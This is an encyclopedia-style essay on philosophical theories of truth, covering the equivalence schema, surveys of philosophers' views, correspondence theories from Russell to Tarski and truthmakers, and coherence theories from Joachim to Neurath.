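# Correspondence, coherence and deflationary theories of truth

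## What a theory of truth has to explain

A theory of truth is a philosophical account of what it is for something people say or think to be true. Philosophers have written about truth since Plato and Aristotle, mostly in passing and mostly assuming that it is some kind of agreement with reality. According to Raatikainen's *Truth and Theories of Truth*, sustained debate began only at the start of the twentieth century, when G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell defended the view that true beliefs correspond to facts against Harold Joachim's coherence theory and William James's pragmatism. Deflationists later rejected the terms of that debate, holding that "true" is a useful word but that truth has no hidden nature for a theory to uncover.

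Three sentences show where the difficulty lies:

- Snow is white.
- Seven is prime.
- Cruelty is wrong.

Most people would readily call all three sentences true, but it is far less clear what they have in common. We can pick up snow and look at it. Nobody has ever come across the number seven, and its being prime (divisible only by itself and one) does not seem to happen at any place or time. Cruelty does happen at places and times, but its wrongness can't be seen in the way its effects can. Some philosophers even deny that moral sentences are true or false. On their view, "Torturing children is wrong", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth*, only expresses the speaker's feelings or values. A theory of truth has to explain either what the three sentences share or why we shouldn't expect them to share much.

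### The word, the concept and the property

"True" is an English adjective, and the German word "wahr" has the same meaning. The concept of truth is what someone grasps in understanding either word, so English and German speakers can share it. The property of being true, if there is one, belongs to the true things themselves, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

An account of the word "true", the concept of truth or the property of truth may leave the other two unexplained. A linguist could describe exactly how English speakers use "water", and a psychologist what a child must grasp to have the concept, without mentioning hydrogen or oxygen, but a chemist asked what water is would start with those elements. A word can also have the grammar of a description without describing anything. "Is true" looks like "is metal", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth*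 (1997) lists ways to resist inferring from this grammar that "is true" expresses a property. One can argue that the logical form of such sentences differs from their surface form, or that predicates in general need not express properties.

Inflationists, who think that truth has a nature, usually take the word "true" to be descriptive, the concept of truth to be explanatory and the property of being true to be substantive. Deflationists disagree with them on different points. Gila Sher, discussing the work of Douglas Edwards, distinguishes radical deflationism, which denies that truth is a property at all, from moderate kinds such as Paul Horwich's minimalism, which accept that truth is a property but deny that it is a substantive one.

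### What truth is and how people test for it

A theory of truth has to explain what it means for a claim to be true, which is a different question from how we find out whether it is true. We can find out whether snow is white by looking at it, and whether seven is prime by trying to divide it. It is harder to say how we find out whether cruelty is wrong, though presumably neither observation nor arithmetic would settle it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with extraterrestrial life. Astrobiologists study whether it is true that such life exists, while philosophers study what it means to say that it is true.

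A reliable test need not reveal the nature of what it detects. Acid turns litmus paper red, but that is not what makes it an acid. The distinction matters because several theories of truth use what look like tests, such as whether a belief fits with one's other beliefs or stands up to investigation. Almost anyone will grant that a belief that clashes with all one's others is probably false. Coherence theorists make the much stronger claim that a belief's truth consists in its fitting with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) explicitly describes the modern coherence theory as an analysis of truth's nature, not just a criterion for recognising it.

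Pragmatists do not accept the distinction between a criterion of truth and a definition of truth as neutral. Critics have long complained that pragmatists confuse the two. Raatikainen observes that this complaint is misdirected, since on the pragmatist view a concept consists in its connections with practice and experience, and it has no further definition beyond them. The critics then have to attack that general view of concepts. Some ordinary cases support the critics, though. All the available evidence may point to the guilt of an innocent person. It either rained on a particular field one morning ten thousand years ago or it did not, and every trace of the weather that day has probably gone. If a claim can be true in cases like these even though no test would show it, no account of testing can be the whole account of truth.

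### What is true or false

Philosophers use the term "truthbearer" for whatever is primarily true or false. The sentence is the obvious candidate, but if Jack likes chocolate and Jill does not, "I like chocolate" is true when he says it and false when she does, and the same sentence can hardly be both. One remedy is to count only particular utterances and inscriptions as truthbearers, since each has its own speaker, place and time. But there are too few of these to cover every truth. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and nobody will ever utter a sentence about more than a tiny fraction of them. The truths about the rest would have no truthbearers.

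Beliefs are another candidate for the things that are true or false, but the word "belief" is ambiguous. It can mean the state of believing, which belongs to one person and may last an afternoon, or the content, which is what the person believes. Only the content seems to be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* adds a problem about complex beliefs. Someone may believe that a baby will be a boy or a girl without believing that it will be a boy or that it will be a girl. The whole belief is true only if one of its parts is true, and perhaps nobody believes either part. So truth and falsehood must apply to things that no one believes.

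Considerations like these lead many philosophers to treat propositions as the things that are true or false. A proposition is what someone says or believes, and sentences in different languages can express the same one, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. But propositions are abstract, which troubles philosophers who want as few abstract objects as possible, and there is no agreed rule for when two sentences express the same proposition rather than two similar ones. Raatikainen declines to take a side and calls sentences or beliefs true wherever it is natural to do so. This is fairly safe for the three example sentences, because what they express hardly varies with who says them.

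The choice of truthbearer matters for working out who disagrees with whom. Truth can belong to some things directly and to others derivatively, much as an organism is healthy and food is healthy because it contributes to the organism's health. On a common view, a sentence is true when it expresses a true proposition. A philosopher might then be a deflationist about the truth of propositions and still give a correspondence theory for sentences, because which proposition a sentence expresses depends on a relation between words and the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the textbook division into rival camps as resting on the pretence that all the theories concern primary truthbearers of the same kind.

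### The equivalence schema

Whatever the truthbearers are, there is a pattern that nearly everyone accepts. Philosophers call it the equivalence schema. It has a version for propositions and a version for sentences:

- The proposition that p is true if and only if p.
- "p" is true if and only if p.

Replacing both occurrences of "p" in the schema ""p" is true if and only if p" with the same declarative sentence gives an instance of the schema, called a T-sentence. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. "Seven is prime" is true if and only if seven is prime. "Cruelty is wrong" is true if and only if cruelty is wrong. The logician Alfred Tarski required any adequate definition of truth for a language to imply all such instances.

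T-sentences have content, but they look empty when we use English to talk about English. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" is plainly informative, because its left side is about a string of German words and its right side is about snow. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white" has the same structure, with the words quoted on the left and used to talk about snow on the right.

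The two versions of the schema differ in strength. If English speakers had used "white" for the colour of coal, snow would have looked just as it does now, but the sentence "Snow is white" would have been false. An instance for sentences therefore holds only because the words mean what they do. The proposition that snow is white could not have been true unless snow had been white, whatever anyone's words meant, so Horwich takes the instances for propositions to hold necessarily. Other deflationists make the stronger claim that the two sides of an instance have the same meaning.

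A few instances of the schema cause trouble. If Jill writes "'I like chocolate' is true if and only if I like chocolate", and the quoted words are Jack's, she is wrong, so the sentence version needs sentences whose content stays fixed. The liar paradox is more serious. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The schema then implies that L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction in ordinary logic. Defenders of every theory have to restrict the schema or change the logic, so the paradox gives none of them an easy advantage.

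With such cases set aside, the dispute is over what, if anything, explains the instances. Together they give the condition under which each proposition is true. The condition for "Snow is white" mentions snow and the condition for "Seven is prime" mentions seven, but no instance states what all truths have in common. Inflationists hold that truth has a nature, which explains why every instance holds. Deflationists reply that truth has no such nature. They take the instances either as the starting point of explanation or as direct consequences of how the word "true" works.

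### Mammals and games

Deflationists who allow that truth is a property say that it is not a *substantive* one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with mammals and with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games. Two mammals share an explanation of why each counts as a mammal, such as their descent from a common family of creatures. Chess and playing catch are both games, but no similar explanation covers both. Deflationists think being true is more like being a game than being a mammal.

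The argument for this starts from particular truths. If anything explains why it is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, it is the country's political history. If anything explains why it is true that the earth revolves around the sun, it is the physics of the solar system. These explanations are unrelated. Explanations for the three example sentences would differ even more, since the first would require optics, the second arithmetic and the third moral argument.

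This is suggestive but not conclusive. One map may be accurate because of the shape of the Norwegian coast and another because of the street plan of Lima. These explanations are also unconnected, yet both maps stand in the same relation to what they depict, and it is reasonable to ask what that relation is. A correspondence theorist thinks truth is like accuracy in maps. To rule this out, the deflationist needs a further argument that no such relation helps explain truth. "Substantive" also has several more exact senses, and truth may be substantive in one but not in another.

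### The rival answers

Correspondence theorists hold that a belief or statement is true when it corresponds to the way things are, usually to a fact. Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Pragmatists and others who favor epistemic theories define truth through inquiry or justification, for example as what investigators would agree on in the end. Deflationists think there is nothing more to say about truth than the equivalence schema and the uses it supports. Pluralists think that truth may consist in one property for claims about snow and another for claims about numbers or about right and wrong. Wyatt and Lynch, in *From one to many*, trace this view to Michael Lynch and Crispin Wright. Wittgenstein, in his later work, advised describing how people use the word "true" instead of looking for a theory.

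### How professional philosophers divide

Three surveys have measured how many philosophers hold some of these views. In 2009, for the first PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers put thirty questions to philosophers at 99 departments, mostly in the English-speaking world, and 931 replied. The question on truth offered three answers: correspondence, deflationary and epistemic. The 2020 survey kept the question and went to a much larger group, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson put the same question to 314 professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Their study came out in 2021, but they submitted it in September 2019, so it does not update the 2020 figures.

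| Accept or lean toward | 2009 survey | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents | Yaden and Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 50.8% | 44.4% | 51.4% | 48.4% |
| Deflationary | 24.8% | 23.8% | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| Epistemic | 6.9% | 5.4% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Other | 17.5% | 26.4% | 16.8% | 19.1% |

Only the first two columns can be compared over time. The column for all respondents in 2020 covers a broader population, counts people under every answer they endorsed (so it adds up to more than 100%) and leaves out those who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. In the comparable departments, support for correspondence fell by 6.4 points, and the growth was in "other" rather than deflationism. In this comparison, "other" includes everyone who endorsed more than one answer, which the 2020 form made easier to do. The organisers' measure of change,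 which allows for a general drop in single answers, shows a swing of 3.4 points away from correspondence.

Correspondence has about twice the support of deflationism, but neither has a secure majority. The coherence theory is missing because it was not an answer option. Its supporters had to choose "epistemic" or "other", and pluralists were in much the same position. The survey is weak evidence about which view is right, but the 2020 data offer a clue to why people hold the views they do. Support for correspondence went with "heavyweight realism" about ontology, roughly the view that questions about what exists have deep and objective answers (a correlation of 0.50), while support for deflationism went with rejecting it (−0.46).

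## Truth as correspondence with the facts

The correspondence theory owes much of its support to how obvious it seems. Someone's claim that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is there. If the cat then leaves, the claim stops being true, although the speaker and the words have not changed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) presents this as the theory's main advantage, since the claim's truth should change when the cat moves if truth is a connection to reality. Even philosophers whose other views suggest a different theory have accepted that truth is agreement with reality, though it is hard to say what that agreement consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kant, who took it for granted that truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object, and the pragmatist William James, who thought any dictionary would confirm that true ideas agree with reality.

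Aristotle wrote in the *Metaphysics* that we speak truly when we say that something is so and it is, or that something is not so and it isn't. This formula mentions neither facts nor correspondence, and some philosophers see it as a forerunner of deflationism rather than of the correspondence theory. Later writers usually took a judgement to correspond to an object. On their view, the judgement that snow is white is true if the predicate "white" fits the thing that "snow" refers to. It is unclear how to extend this view to judgements that do not attach one predicate to one subject, such as "If it snows, the road will close". A theory on which truths correspond to facts is not limited to subject-predicate judgements, and Moore and Russell gave it its classic form early in the twentieth century.

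Moore and Russell came to the correspondence theory by giving up a simpler view. Around 1900, both held that a true proposition is a fact, rather than something that corresponds to one. False propositions were a problem for this view because they would have to be things just like facts, except false. By about 1910, neither philosopher could believe that such things existed.

In *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell set three requirements for a theory of truth. It must allow for falsehood. It must make truth a property of beliefs and statements, so that a world of mere matter would contain facts but no truths. And it must make the truth of a belief depend on something outside the belief. Anyone who believes that Charles I died in his bed is wrong because he was executed on a scaffold in 1649, however vivid or carefully formed the belief is.

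Russell's main example was Othello's false belief that Desdemona loves Cassio. Othello can't be related to an object called "Desdemona's love for Cassio", because there is no such love. Russell therefore took believing to be a relation between four separate things: Othello, Desdemona, loving and Cassio. The belief puts the last three in an order, so believing that Cassio loves Desdemona is a different belief. Othello's belief would be true if those three things, in that order, formed a unit, namely Desdemona's love for Cassio. This unit, which does not include Othello's mind, would be the corresponding fact. On Russell's account, minds create beliefs but, with rare exceptions, do not make them true.

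### Two definitions

Correspondence theorists now usually choose between two definitions, which differ over what it is to be false:

- **By facts.** A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to some fact, and false if and only if it corresponds to no fact.
- **By states of affairs.** A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to a state of affairs that obtains, and false if and only if it corresponds to one that does not obtain.

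A state of affairs is a way for things to be, such as snow's being white or snow's being green. It obtains if things are that way, and a state of affairs that obtains is a fact. So defining truth as correspondence to a fact agrees with defining it as correspondence to a state of affairs that obtains. If truth is defined by facts, falsehood can be defined as the absence of a corresponding fact, as Russell did in 1912. This is economical, but it implies that tables and dogs are false, since they correspond to no facts either. We could restrict the definition to truthbearers, though some philosophers doubt that we can say what a truthbearer is without mentioning truth and falsehood.

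Defining truth by states of affairs avoids the problem with tables. It also allows for sentences that are neither true nor false, since a sentence might correspond to no state of affairs. But it requires us to accept that reality includes states of affairs that don't obtain, such as snow's being green. Many philosophers find these as hard to believe in as Moore and Russell found false propositions.

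Russell tried another approach in his 1918 lectures, *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*. He held that "Socrates is dead" and "Socrates is not dead" both correspond to the same fact, Socrates' death, but the first is "true to" that fact and the second is "false to" it. Few correspondence theorists have kept this version. It is hard to say which fact a given falsehood is false to, or what prevents a truth from also being false to some other fact.

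All of these define the property of being true, and most correspondence theorists would deny that the word "true" means "corresponds to a fact". They can also say that people may recognise truths without checking for correspondence, which is part of their answer to the objection that nobody can compare a belief with reality.

### Shared structure

The definitions leave open what correspondence is. On the most ambitious account, a true sentence and its fact have matching parts in matching positions:

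| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence** | "The cat" | "is on" | "the mat" |
| **Fact** | the cat | being on | the mat |

In the sentence "The cat is on the mat", "the cat" refers to a certain animal, "the mat" refers to a certain mat, and "is on" expresses a relation. The sentence is true because the relation holds between the animal and the mat in the order the sentence gives. "The mat is on the cat" has the same parts in a different order, and it is false because no fact matches it.

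This account answers an old objection, based on George Berkeley's claim that an idea can be like nothing but another idea, that a sentence cannot resemble a fact. The sentence about the cat does not look or sound like a cat on a mat, but it shares a structure with the fact, much as a musical score shares one with a performance. The account also makes correspondence less mysterious. If correspondence is built up from the relations between words and things, it is no odder that a remark made today can correspond to Charles I's execution in 1649 than that the name "Charles I" can refer to a dead king. Anyone who finds such reference unintelligible is objecting to the whole idea that words are about things, and not just to one theory of truth.

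J. L. Austin, who defended a correspondence theory in 1950, thought it was a mistake to say that true statements share a structure with the facts, because this reads the features of language back into the world. He proposed that conventions connect whole statements with situations, without matching their parts. But people who understand "The cat is on the mat" and know the word "piano" can understand "The cat is on the piano" without learning a new convention, so the meanings of the parts evidently help determine which situation a statement is connected with. Raatikainen nevertheless finds that correspondence theorists have moved towards looser conceptions like Austin's. He cites Philip Kitcher's comparison of scientific theories with the map of the London Underground, which is selective and partly conventional but can still be accurate for its purpose. A looser relation is more plausible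 but explains less about why a particular sentence corresponds to a particular part of the world.

### "Not", "or" and "all"

Shared structure works well for "The cat is on the mat", but it gets awkward for sentences that contain logical words. If every true sentence needs a matching fact, then "The cat is not on the mat" needs a negative fact, with something in it that matches "not". "The cat is on the mat or in the garden" needs a disjunctive fact, in addition to the fact that the cat is on the mat or the fact that it is in the garden. "There are no hobbits", an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would have to correspond to something in reality, even though its point is that something is missing from reality.

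The case for general facts is stronger. Russell argued that a list of every particular fact in the universe would not describe it completely until we added that these were *all* the particular facts, which is itself a general fact.

Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* appeared in 1921, tried to keep the number of facts down with a view called logical atomism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism* describes its metaphysical side as the view that the world consists of many independent things, which come together to form facts. Only the simplest sentences, the atomic ones, are true by corresponding to facts. Rules then settle the truth of all the others:

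- "Not-A" is true if and only if A is false.
- "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true.
- "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.

This kind of procedure is recursive, meaning that we can apply the rules to their own results, however long the sentence. If we pretend that "The cat is on the mat" and "The cat is asleep" are atomic, and the cat is lying awake on the mat, then the first sentence is true and the second is false. The rule for "not" makes "The cat is not asleep" true, and the rule for "and" then makes "The cat is on the mat and not asleep" true. We needed one fact, that the cat is on the mat, and no object for "not" or "and" to stand for. Wittgenstein said his fundamental idea was that the logical words do not represent anything, and Russell told his audience not to look around the world for an object called "or".

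Strictly speaking, atomists abandon both definitions of truth given above, because they hold that most truths have no corresponding fact of their own. But they still explain every truth by saying which atomic sentences correspond to facts and which do not.

Negative truths remain the hardest problem. For the atomist, "The cat is not asleep" is true because no fact corresponds to "The cat is asleep". Yet a missing fact is not a thing in the world, so nothing seems to make the negative sentence true. Russell reluctantly accepted negative facts. According to Patterson's *The Logical Structure of Russell's Negative Facts*, he recalled that when he did so at Harvard in 1914 it "nearly produced a riot", and he later denied that there were any. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong instead proposed a single "totality fact", which is that the positive facts are all the facts there are. If the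 cat's being asleep isn't among them, the cat is not asleep. This replaces many negative facts with one, but that one is general and arguably negative itself, since it rules out any further facts.

General truths raise a similar difficulty. Wittgenstein seems to have wanted to treat "All the cats are on the mat" as a long, perhaps infinite, conjunction of sentences such as "Tom is on the mat" and "Felix is on the mat". But the conjunction doesn't imply the general sentence unless Tom, Felix and the rest are all the cats, which is why Russell accepted general facts. The recursive rules don't work at all for some sentences. Suppose the cat was not hungry and made no sound. "If the cat had been hungry, it would have miaowed" and "If the cat had been hungry, it would have barked" then both combine two false sentences, so the truth or falsehood of their parts can't explain why the first may be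 true while the second is false. The atomists also never settled which sentences are atomic.

### Tarski's definition

Alfred Tarski's work on truth, which he published in the 1930s, offers a way to take the recursion one step further, below the level of whole sentences. Take a tiny fragment of German with two names, "Schnee" and "Kohle", and one predicate, "ist weiss". Let us add that putting "nicht" in front of a sentence makes a new sentence, and so does putting "oder" between two sentences. The fragment then contains infinitely many sentences, but a few clauses in English define truth for all of them:

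1. "Schnee" refers to snow, and "Kohle" refers to coal.
2. A thing satisfies "ist weiss" if and only if it is white.
3. A name followed by "ist weiss" is true if and only if what the name refers to satisfies "ist weiss".
4. "Nicht A" is true if and only if A is not true.
5. "A oder B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.

By clause 4, "Nicht Kohle ist weiss" is true if and only if "Kohle ist weiss" is not true. By clause 3, "Kohle ist weiss" is not true if and only if what "Kohle" refers to does not satisfy "ist weiss". By clauses 1 and 2, this is so if and only if coal is not white. Together these steps give a T-sentence: "Nicht Kohle ist weiss" is true if and only if coal is not white. The same steps yield a T-sentence for every sentence in the fragment, which is what Tarski required of a definition of truth.

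No clause mentions facts, not even atomic ones. Satisfaction also copes with "all". If we add the sentence "Alles ist weiss", we can say that it is true if and only if everything satisfies "ist weiss". We need no infinite conjunction, and it doesn't matter that most things have no name. (Predicates for relations, such as "is on", require a slightly more complicated notion, satisfaction by ordered sequences of things.)

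Tarski wanted to define truth without relying on any unexplained semantic notion, such as reference. Because the language has a fixed vocabulary, he could define reference by listing each word with what it refers to. In the fragment, we can define "x refers to y" as "x is 'Schnee' and y is snow, or x is 'Kohle' and y is coal".

Hartry Field objected to this list of names and their bearers. *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (Field 1972) compares it with a definition of valence, the number that chemists use to summarise how an element combines with others. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence by listing each element with its number, such as +1 for potassium and −2 for sulphur. Every entry might have been correct, but the list would not have explained why potassium has the valence it does. Chemists explained this in the early twentieth century by the structure of atoms. Field thought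 that the list of names explained just as little. If lists were enough, he remarked, we could even reconcile witchcraft with physics by defining spell-casting with a list of each witch and her victim, provided that witches had cast only finitely many spells.

Field did not think Tarski's achievement was trivial. The clauses for sentences show how the truth of a complex expression depends on what its simplest parts refer to or apply to, and logicians often need nothing more. But Field argued that Tarski had explained truth in terms of reference and left reference unexplained. Tarski's theory still needed an account of how people's use of "Schnee" connects that sound with snow. Field hoped that causal theories of reference, which Saul Kripke and others were then developing, would supply much of this account, though he did not expect causes to explain reference completely. On such a theory,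 "Cicero" refers to Cicero partly because a chain of speakers passed the name down to us from people who knew him.

If somebody completes the repair, the truth of "Schnee ist weiss" will depend on both the colour of snow and what connects the German words with snow and with white things. According to Raatikainen, Michael Devitt holds that this would be a genuine correspondence theory, whereas Tarski's own version, with its lists, has a deflationist flavour. The repaired theory relates words to things instead of sentences to facts, but truth still depends on that relation to the world. Others see no need for the repair. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, the prevailing interpretation already counts Tarski's theory as a correspondence theory in Aristotle's tradition. Donald Davidson thought that satisfaction was all that remained of correspondence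 and that reference needed no further explanation.

The repaired theory has its own difficulties. Newton's word "mass" seems not to have referred determinately to either rest mass or relativistic mass, which relativity theory distinguishes. Yet he would surely have spoken truly if he had said that the earth has more mass than the moon. "John believes that snow is white" seems to relate John to whatever "that snow is white" refers to. This looks like a proposition or a state of affairs, the kind of thing corresponding to a whole sentence that the theory was supposed to do without. A causal theory of reference also has no obvious way to explain reference to numbers, which don't cause anything.

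### The slingshot

Anyone who defends a correspondence theory that relies on facts has to answer an argument that there is at most one fact. Alonzo Church and Kurt Gödel devised the earliest versions in the 1940s. Philosophers call such arguments slingshots because a small weapon is supposed to bring down a giant. Davidson used one against the correspondence theory in 1969.

He needed an odd description: "the x such that x is Diogenes and snow is white". It picks out Diogenes if snow is white and picks out nothing if it is not. The argument takes any sentence S that corresponds to the fact that snow is white, together with any other truth, such as that grass is green:

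1. S corresponds to the fact that snow is white.
2. So S corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and snow is white) = (the x such that x is Diogenes).
3. So S corresponds to the fact that (the x such that x is Diogenes and grass is green) = (the x such that x is Diogenes).
4. So S corresponds to the fact that grass is green.

The steps to lines 2 and 4 rely on the *substitution of logical equivalents*: after the words "the fact that", we may replace a sentence with any logically equivalent one. The long identity in line 2 is true in exactly the cases in which snow is white, and the one in line 3 in exactly the cases in which grass is green. The step to line 3 relies on the *substitution of co-referring terms*: if two terms refer to the same thing and we may swap them in a sentence that stands alone, we may also swap them when that sentence follows "the fact that". Since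 snow is white and grass is green, both descriptions refer to Diogenes.

The example of grass was arbitrary, so S corresponds to every fact, and so does every other true sentence. All truths then correspond to one Big Fact, and saying that a sentence corresponds to it only means that the sentence is true.

Most defenders reject one or both premises, with good reason. "Snow is white" is about snow, while the identity in line 2 is also about a Greek philosopher. If facts have parts, as they must on the structural account, these are different facts even though the sentences are logically equivalent. The terms being swapped are descriptions, which behave differently from names. "Cicero" and "the denouncer of Catiline" pick out the same man, but the fact that Cicero denounced Catiline is part of Roman history, and it hardly seems to be the same as the fact that the denouncer of Catiline denounced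 Catiline. The argument is still useful against anyone who appeals to facts without saying when two descriptions pick out the same one. It doesn't apply to the repaired version of Tarski's theory, which doesn't use facts.

### Are facts shadows of sentences?

P. F. Strawson and W. V. Quine suspected, more generally, that facts are not independent of true sentences. We can point to a cat or a mat, but we seem able to specify a fact only by putting a true sentence after the words "the fact that". Quine concluded that facts are fictions, "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence". If he is right, every truth has a matching fact only because we derive the fact from the true sentence, so the match does not explain what makes the sentence true.

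Defenders reply that we need facts because things and properties are not enough. Othello, Desdemona and loving could all exist without Othello's loving Desdemona, and his loving her is different from her loving him, although both involve the same people and the same relation. Something in the world has to make these differences. Defenders also point out that some facts are observable. One can see *that the cat is on the mat*, which is not the same as seeing both the cat and the mat, since a person might see both in a mirror and be unable to tell which was on top.

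Neither reply would persuade a determined sceptic, who can say that Othello loves Desdemona without agreeing that there is an additional entity, his loving her. Because facts look just like our sentences, Strawson and Quine suspect that we have projected them onto the world. Defenders of facts assume, unless they find a reason not to, that our sentences have the structure they do because the world has a similar one. A correspondence theorist who shares Strawson and Quine's suspicion can explain truth through reference and satisfaction instead, or replace facts with items less like sentences, such as events.

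### Truthmakers

Many philosophers who have doubts about correspondence still feel that truths depend on the world. Michael Dummett wrote in 1959 that philosophers had abandoned the correspondence theory, but he thought it had got one thing right: a statement is true only if something in the world makes it so. This is the truthmaker principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version that does not use the word "true":

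- If p, then there is some x such that, necessarily, if x exists, then p.

The cat alone cannot make "The cat is on the mat" true, because the same cat could have existed and been in the garden. Armstrong argued from examples like this that truthmakers, the things that make sentences true, must be facts, which he called states of affairs. Others prefer events, or particular instances of properties, such as this cat's present position. Truthmakers and sentences need not match one to one. Any cat or dog makes "There is at least one animal" true, and a single cat can make many sentences true.

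The truthmaker principle is weaker than the correspondence theory as an account of truth. Correspondence theorists try to define truth, while most truthmaker theorists want to know what the world must contain, given what is true. Using the principle as a definition would be circular, because it would define a truth as whatever something makes true. A deflationist can accept the version without the word "true" as a claim about cats and snow, and still deny that truth has a nature.

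The truthmaker principle is more demanding in another respect. An atomist can say that "There are no hobbits" is true because no fact corresponds to any sentence saying of something that it is a hobbit. Anyone who accepts the truthmaker principle without exceptions has to find something whose existence guarantees that there are no hobbits. Some philosophers therefore accept only a weaker principle, that two possible worlds cannot differ in what is true without differing in what exists or in what properties things have. "There are no hobbits" satisfies this principle without requiring a negative fact, because any world in which it was false would contain a hobbit.

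## Truth as coherence among beliefs

Coherence theorists explain why a belief such as "The cat is on the mat" is true only by how it fits with other beliefs, whereas correspondence theorists point to something that is not a belief, such as a fact or the cat itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* states the general form of the coherence theory as the claim that the true propositions are exactly those that cohere with a "specified set" of propositions. Coherence theorists then have to say what coherence is and which set is the specified one.

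The weakest coherence relation anyone has proposed is consistency. Some mathematicians have thought it sufficient for truth in mathematics, but it is too weak in general. Suppose the specified set contains everything people now believe, and none of it settles whether Jane Austen drank tea on her twentieth birthday. "She drank tea that day" and "She drank no tea that day" are each consistent with the set. If coherence were just consistency, both would be true, although they contradict each other.

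Entailment avoids the contradiction, because a set of beliefs that leaves the question of the tea open entails neither answer, so neither is true. The British idealist F. H. Bradley preferred a third relation, mutual explanatory support. If the street is wet and a neighbour comes in with a dripping umbrella, rain explains both, and each makes rain more credible. Unlike entailment, this support comes in degrees.

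The specified set is normally a set of beliefs, so a coherence theorist must say whose beliefs it contains. James O. Young, who has defended the theory since the 1990s, chooses the largest consistent set of propositions that actual people currently believe. He requires consistency because people contradict themselves and one another, but there may be no single largest consistent set. Suppose people believe that Ann was in Bath on Monday, that Bob was in Bath on Monday, and that the two were never in Bath on the same day. Any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not, and dropping any one leaves a consistent set of the same size.

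Beliefs also change, and Hilary Putnam thought that a statement can lose its justification but not its truth (Brons 2016, *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*). In 1981 he therefore connected truth with what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. Philosophers often class this as a coherence theory in which the specified set is the beliefs that people like us would hold at the limit of inquiry, though Putnam refused the label. Some idealists seem to have chosen the beliefs of an omniscient being instead. That set leaves no question open, but an omniscient being is one that knows every truth, so the definition is circular. Other philosophers limit the coherence theory to particular subjects, such as ethics, where many already justify moral beliefs by reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgements and principles.

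### The idealists' argument

Idealists argue from the metaphysical view that reality is inseparable from thought and is something like a system of beliefs or experience. On this view, a belief has nothing outside the system to correspond to, so its truth can only consist in its place in the system.

Harold Joachim developed this view in *The Nature of Truth* (1906). In the part reprinted as *Coherence Theory of Truth*, he equates truth with being conceivable. For him, to conceive something is to think it through as part of a "significant whole", in which every element helps determine every other. We can picture a centaur easily but cannot conceive it in this sense, because its organs could not work together in any way that fits what we know of anatomy. The far side of the earth is conceivable because astronomy requires it to exist, even though people once found it hard to picture anyone walking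 about there. Joachim was explicit that he wanted the nature of truth, not a criterion for recognising it. On his view, a proposition such as "2 + 2 = 4", taken alone, is a fragment of the system and hardly deserves to be called true.

The argument depends on an idealist premise that few philosophers now accept. In *What Is Truth?*, a review of Joachim's book, Russell (1906) attacked an assumption behind that premise, that everything is modified by its relations to everything else, including the relation of being known. Seeing a bank clerk get off a bus, he objected, does not turn the clerk into a hippopotamus. Russell also mocked the idea that every single judgement is only partly true. If one man swears that another committed murder and the accused swears that he did not, he argued, a jury of idealists should find the accused half guilty. Degrees of truth avoid this result, since one man's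 story can be much truer than the other's. But if no single truth is quite true, then that claim is not quite true either. Joachim had seen this difficulty and conceded that his theory was not fully adequate.

### From testing beliefs to defining truth

Other arguments for coherence start from how we test beliefs. The American philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that we test them by coherence even when we seem to be doing something else. *Coherence as a Test for Truth* (Stern 2004) quotes several of his examples. We cannot perceive past events, so we judge claims about them by how much else we would have to give up if we rejected them. Most people would say that "2 + 2 = 4" is obvious, but if challenged, they would point out that rejecting it would mean rejecting all of arithmetic.

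Blanshard then argued from the test of truth to its nature. If truth were correspondence with facts outside our beliefs, nothing would guarantee that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs matched those facts, and coherence would not be the test of truth. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth cannot be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher objected that this works only if coherence is an *infallible* test. Blanshard's examples make it plausible that we rely on coherence, but not that coherence never misleads us, and beliefs can pass a fallible test of truth without being true. In 1934, A. C. Ewing had already accepted something like coherence as the criterion of truth while denying that it was truth's nature.

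Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel reached a coherence theory without idealism. They belonged to the movement around the Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s. They argued that we can compare statements only with other statements, because we cannot step outside our beliefs to check one against reality. Moritz Schlick, who led the Circle, thought this was plainly false. He argued that if he read in his guidebook that a cathedral had two spires, he could compare the statement with reality by looking at the cathedral.

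Neurath's side can reply that looking gives Schlick a new belief, that there are two spires, and that he compares the guidebook with this belief. Donald Davidson later argued similarly that sensations cause beliefs, but only a belief can be a reason for another belief. John McDowell disagrees, holding that a perceptual experience can itself be a reason. Ginsborg (2006), in *Reasons for Belief*, answers that experiences count as reasons in one sense of the word, but not in Davidson's sense.

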